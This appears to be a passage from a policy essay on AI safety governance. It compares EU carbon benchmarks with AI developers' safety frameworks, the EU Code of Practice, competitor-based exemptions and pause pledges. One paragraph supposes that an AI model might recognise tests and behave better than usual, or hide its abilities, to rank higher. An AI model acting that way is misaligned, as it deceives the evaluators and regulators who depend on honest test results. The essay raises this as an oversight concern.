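Because SaferAI scores written commitments, a company with careful staff and a vague framework would score badly, while one that ignored its own excellent framework would score well. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. A company gains little by writing promises to suit the criteria while the score affects only its reputation, but it would have a strong reason to do so if billions of euros' worth of computing power depended on the score.

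Outside auditors could help, depending on what they check. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for roughly annual outside reviews, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can confirm that the company ran its tests, but not that the tests were good enough. Seven of the 12 frameworks that SaferAI scored did not provide for an internal audit.

The EU's code requires more of developers who sign it. They agree to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models. After release, they must also give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. But a developer can release a model without independent tests if it searches early enough and finds no qualified evaluator. The code also makes exceptions for some models.

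A kiln emits the same amount whether or not a verifier is watching, but an AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. The European Commission's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated, and the code requires evaluators to use methods that make deception less likely. If these methods fail, a model could move up a ranking by getting better at spotting tests, and its developer might not know the reason.

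### Standards that follow competitors

EU benchmarks are relative, but the falling cap and the minimum cuts set absolute limits. AI rules also compare models and companies with each other, but some of these comparisons can loosen a requirement.

The EU's code reduces the checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this clause for a particular risk, a developer has to show three things:

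- The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, apart from minor differences, on tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question.
- No other known difference makes the risk materially greater.

The developer can then skip independent testing for that risk before release and does not have to give outside evaluators access afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, such models can also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety frameworks and model reports.

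The clause is less permissive than its name suggests. To use it, a developer has to know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. The code assumes developers have this knowledge of their own models but not of a competitor's. The developer also still has to judge whether the new model's risks are acceptable. A competitor's carelessness would therefore not normally lower the standard.

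The greater danger is gradual drift. A model sold before the code appeared can serve as a reference without passing the code's full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Developers may also ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The clause does not prevent a chain of comparisons, in which model B relies on model A and, once assessed, serves as the reference for model C. Ten increases of 2% each would compound to about 22%. Comparing each new model with the first in the chain would prevent this.

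Another exemption does depend on competitors. The code's security requirements do not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But it lets one company end the security obligations for many other models by publishing a powerful one.

Companies' own frameworks contain broader clauses. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

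Stelling and colleagues found similar clauses elsewhere. Unlike the previous version, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework let the company consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so the model could stay below the threshold if a competitor's model was equally dangerous.

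Each clause is defensible by itself, since withholding a dangerous ability may achieve little if it is already freely available. But when several companies have such clauses, the clauses can reduce total protection. Suppose three companies' safeguards have strengths of 10, 8 and 6 on an invented scale, and the two stronger companies may drop to one point above the weakest. If the weakest company cuts its safeguards to 4, the others may cut theirs to 5. Total protection would then fall from 24 to 14, even though both stronger companies kept their promise to stay ahead of the weakest.

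Comparisons with competitors can also lead a developer to strengthen its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new policy also commits Anthropic to matching competitors' safeguards when these are more effective and cost about the same. This is close to the idea behind the EU's benchmarks, but with a limit on cost. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

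AI developers' safety commitments have mostly weakened recently. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

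If all companies weakened their safeguards equally, a pure ranking would not change, but grading against a fixed standard would show the decline. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* use absolute standards, so all companies could pass or all could fail. In the previous edition (2025), they concluded that practices across the industry were below the level of the EU's code.

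### The argument from foreign competition

Anthropic explained its decision with an argument familiar to European steelmakers. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive made the same point about commitments that a company keeps alone while its competitors are "blazing ahead".

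This is a leakage argument, and it may be stronger for AI than for cement. A tonne of CO2 does the same harm after production moves abroad, but a careless developer could make a catastrophe more likely by taking the lead.

The EU's experience is still a reason for caution about exempting AI developers that are exposed to competition. Its carbon-leakage list covered sectors with 94% of industrial emissions, and a sector could qualify without evidence that its companies would leave. Nearly every leading AI developer can point to a foreign competitor, so a similar exemption would probably cover them all.

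The argument also depends on how close the less careful competitors are. A lab two years ahead could pause for six months and keep its lead, but a lab one month ahead could not. The less careful competitors are also not always foreign. The institute gave three failing grades, one each to a company from the United States, China and Europe.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that all these offers depend on well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical, verifiable terms. No company has committed to going first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause. A condition this demanding requires nothing of a company until governments negotiate an agreement,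 although it is reasonable to want others to join.

A government could ask for something in return for an exemption, as the Commission proposed in 2026 for free allowances. For example, a developer that wanted to loosen a safeguard because of a competitor might have to name the competing model, publish tests of both models, and restore the safeguard once the competitor improved. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a small step in this direction.

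Rules for market access can partly do for AI what CBAM does for steel. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based, so an American or Chinese company that wants European customers has to meet the same requirements as Mistral. But the rules do not cover models that foreign companies use or sell only outside Europe, just as CBAM does not help European exporters compete abroad. This gap matters more for AI because a catastrophe that starts in another country can still harm Europeans.

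### Raising the minimum

The best argument for comparing developers is that it shows regulators which safeguards are practical. Regulators may not otherwise know, and companies have reason to exaggerate the difficulty. If one company already uses a safeguard, its competitors can't easily claim that it is impossible or ruinously expensive. EU benchmarks have the same advantage when a clean plant makes the same product as a dirty one.

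FAR.AI used its results in this way when it published, alongside the leaderboard, a minimum standard made up entirely of defences other developers already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models to test most closely. Stelling and colleagues argue from earlier research that public comparison may also motivate companies that care about recruitment and their relations with regulators.

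A minimum standard is better suited to preventing misuse than a reward for the best developer. The climate is affected by total emissions, so a tonne saved at the cleanest plant is as good as one saved at the dirtiest. But if the best-protected of four AI models becomes twice as hard to abuse, an attacker can still use the weakest, and the public is hardly any safer. The closest EU rule is the one for the dirtiest fifth of plants, although an AI version should apply to every developer below a fixed standard, however many there are.

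The government would also have to apply the standard before a developer releases its model. Dirtier French plants were somewhat more likely to close after benchmarks began, and a closed plant stops emitting. But a developer that leaves the market can publish its model for anyone to download, and nobody can then recall every copy.

Supporters of a larger share for safer developers could fairly object that a minimum standard gives companies no reason to improve once they have met it. A staged system would partly address this. A developer might be allowed to offer a model with dangerous abilities to vetted customers after passing one test, and to the general public after passing a harder one. Companies would then benefit from better safeguards, but all would face the same fixed tests, and none could qualify just by outperforming weak competitors.
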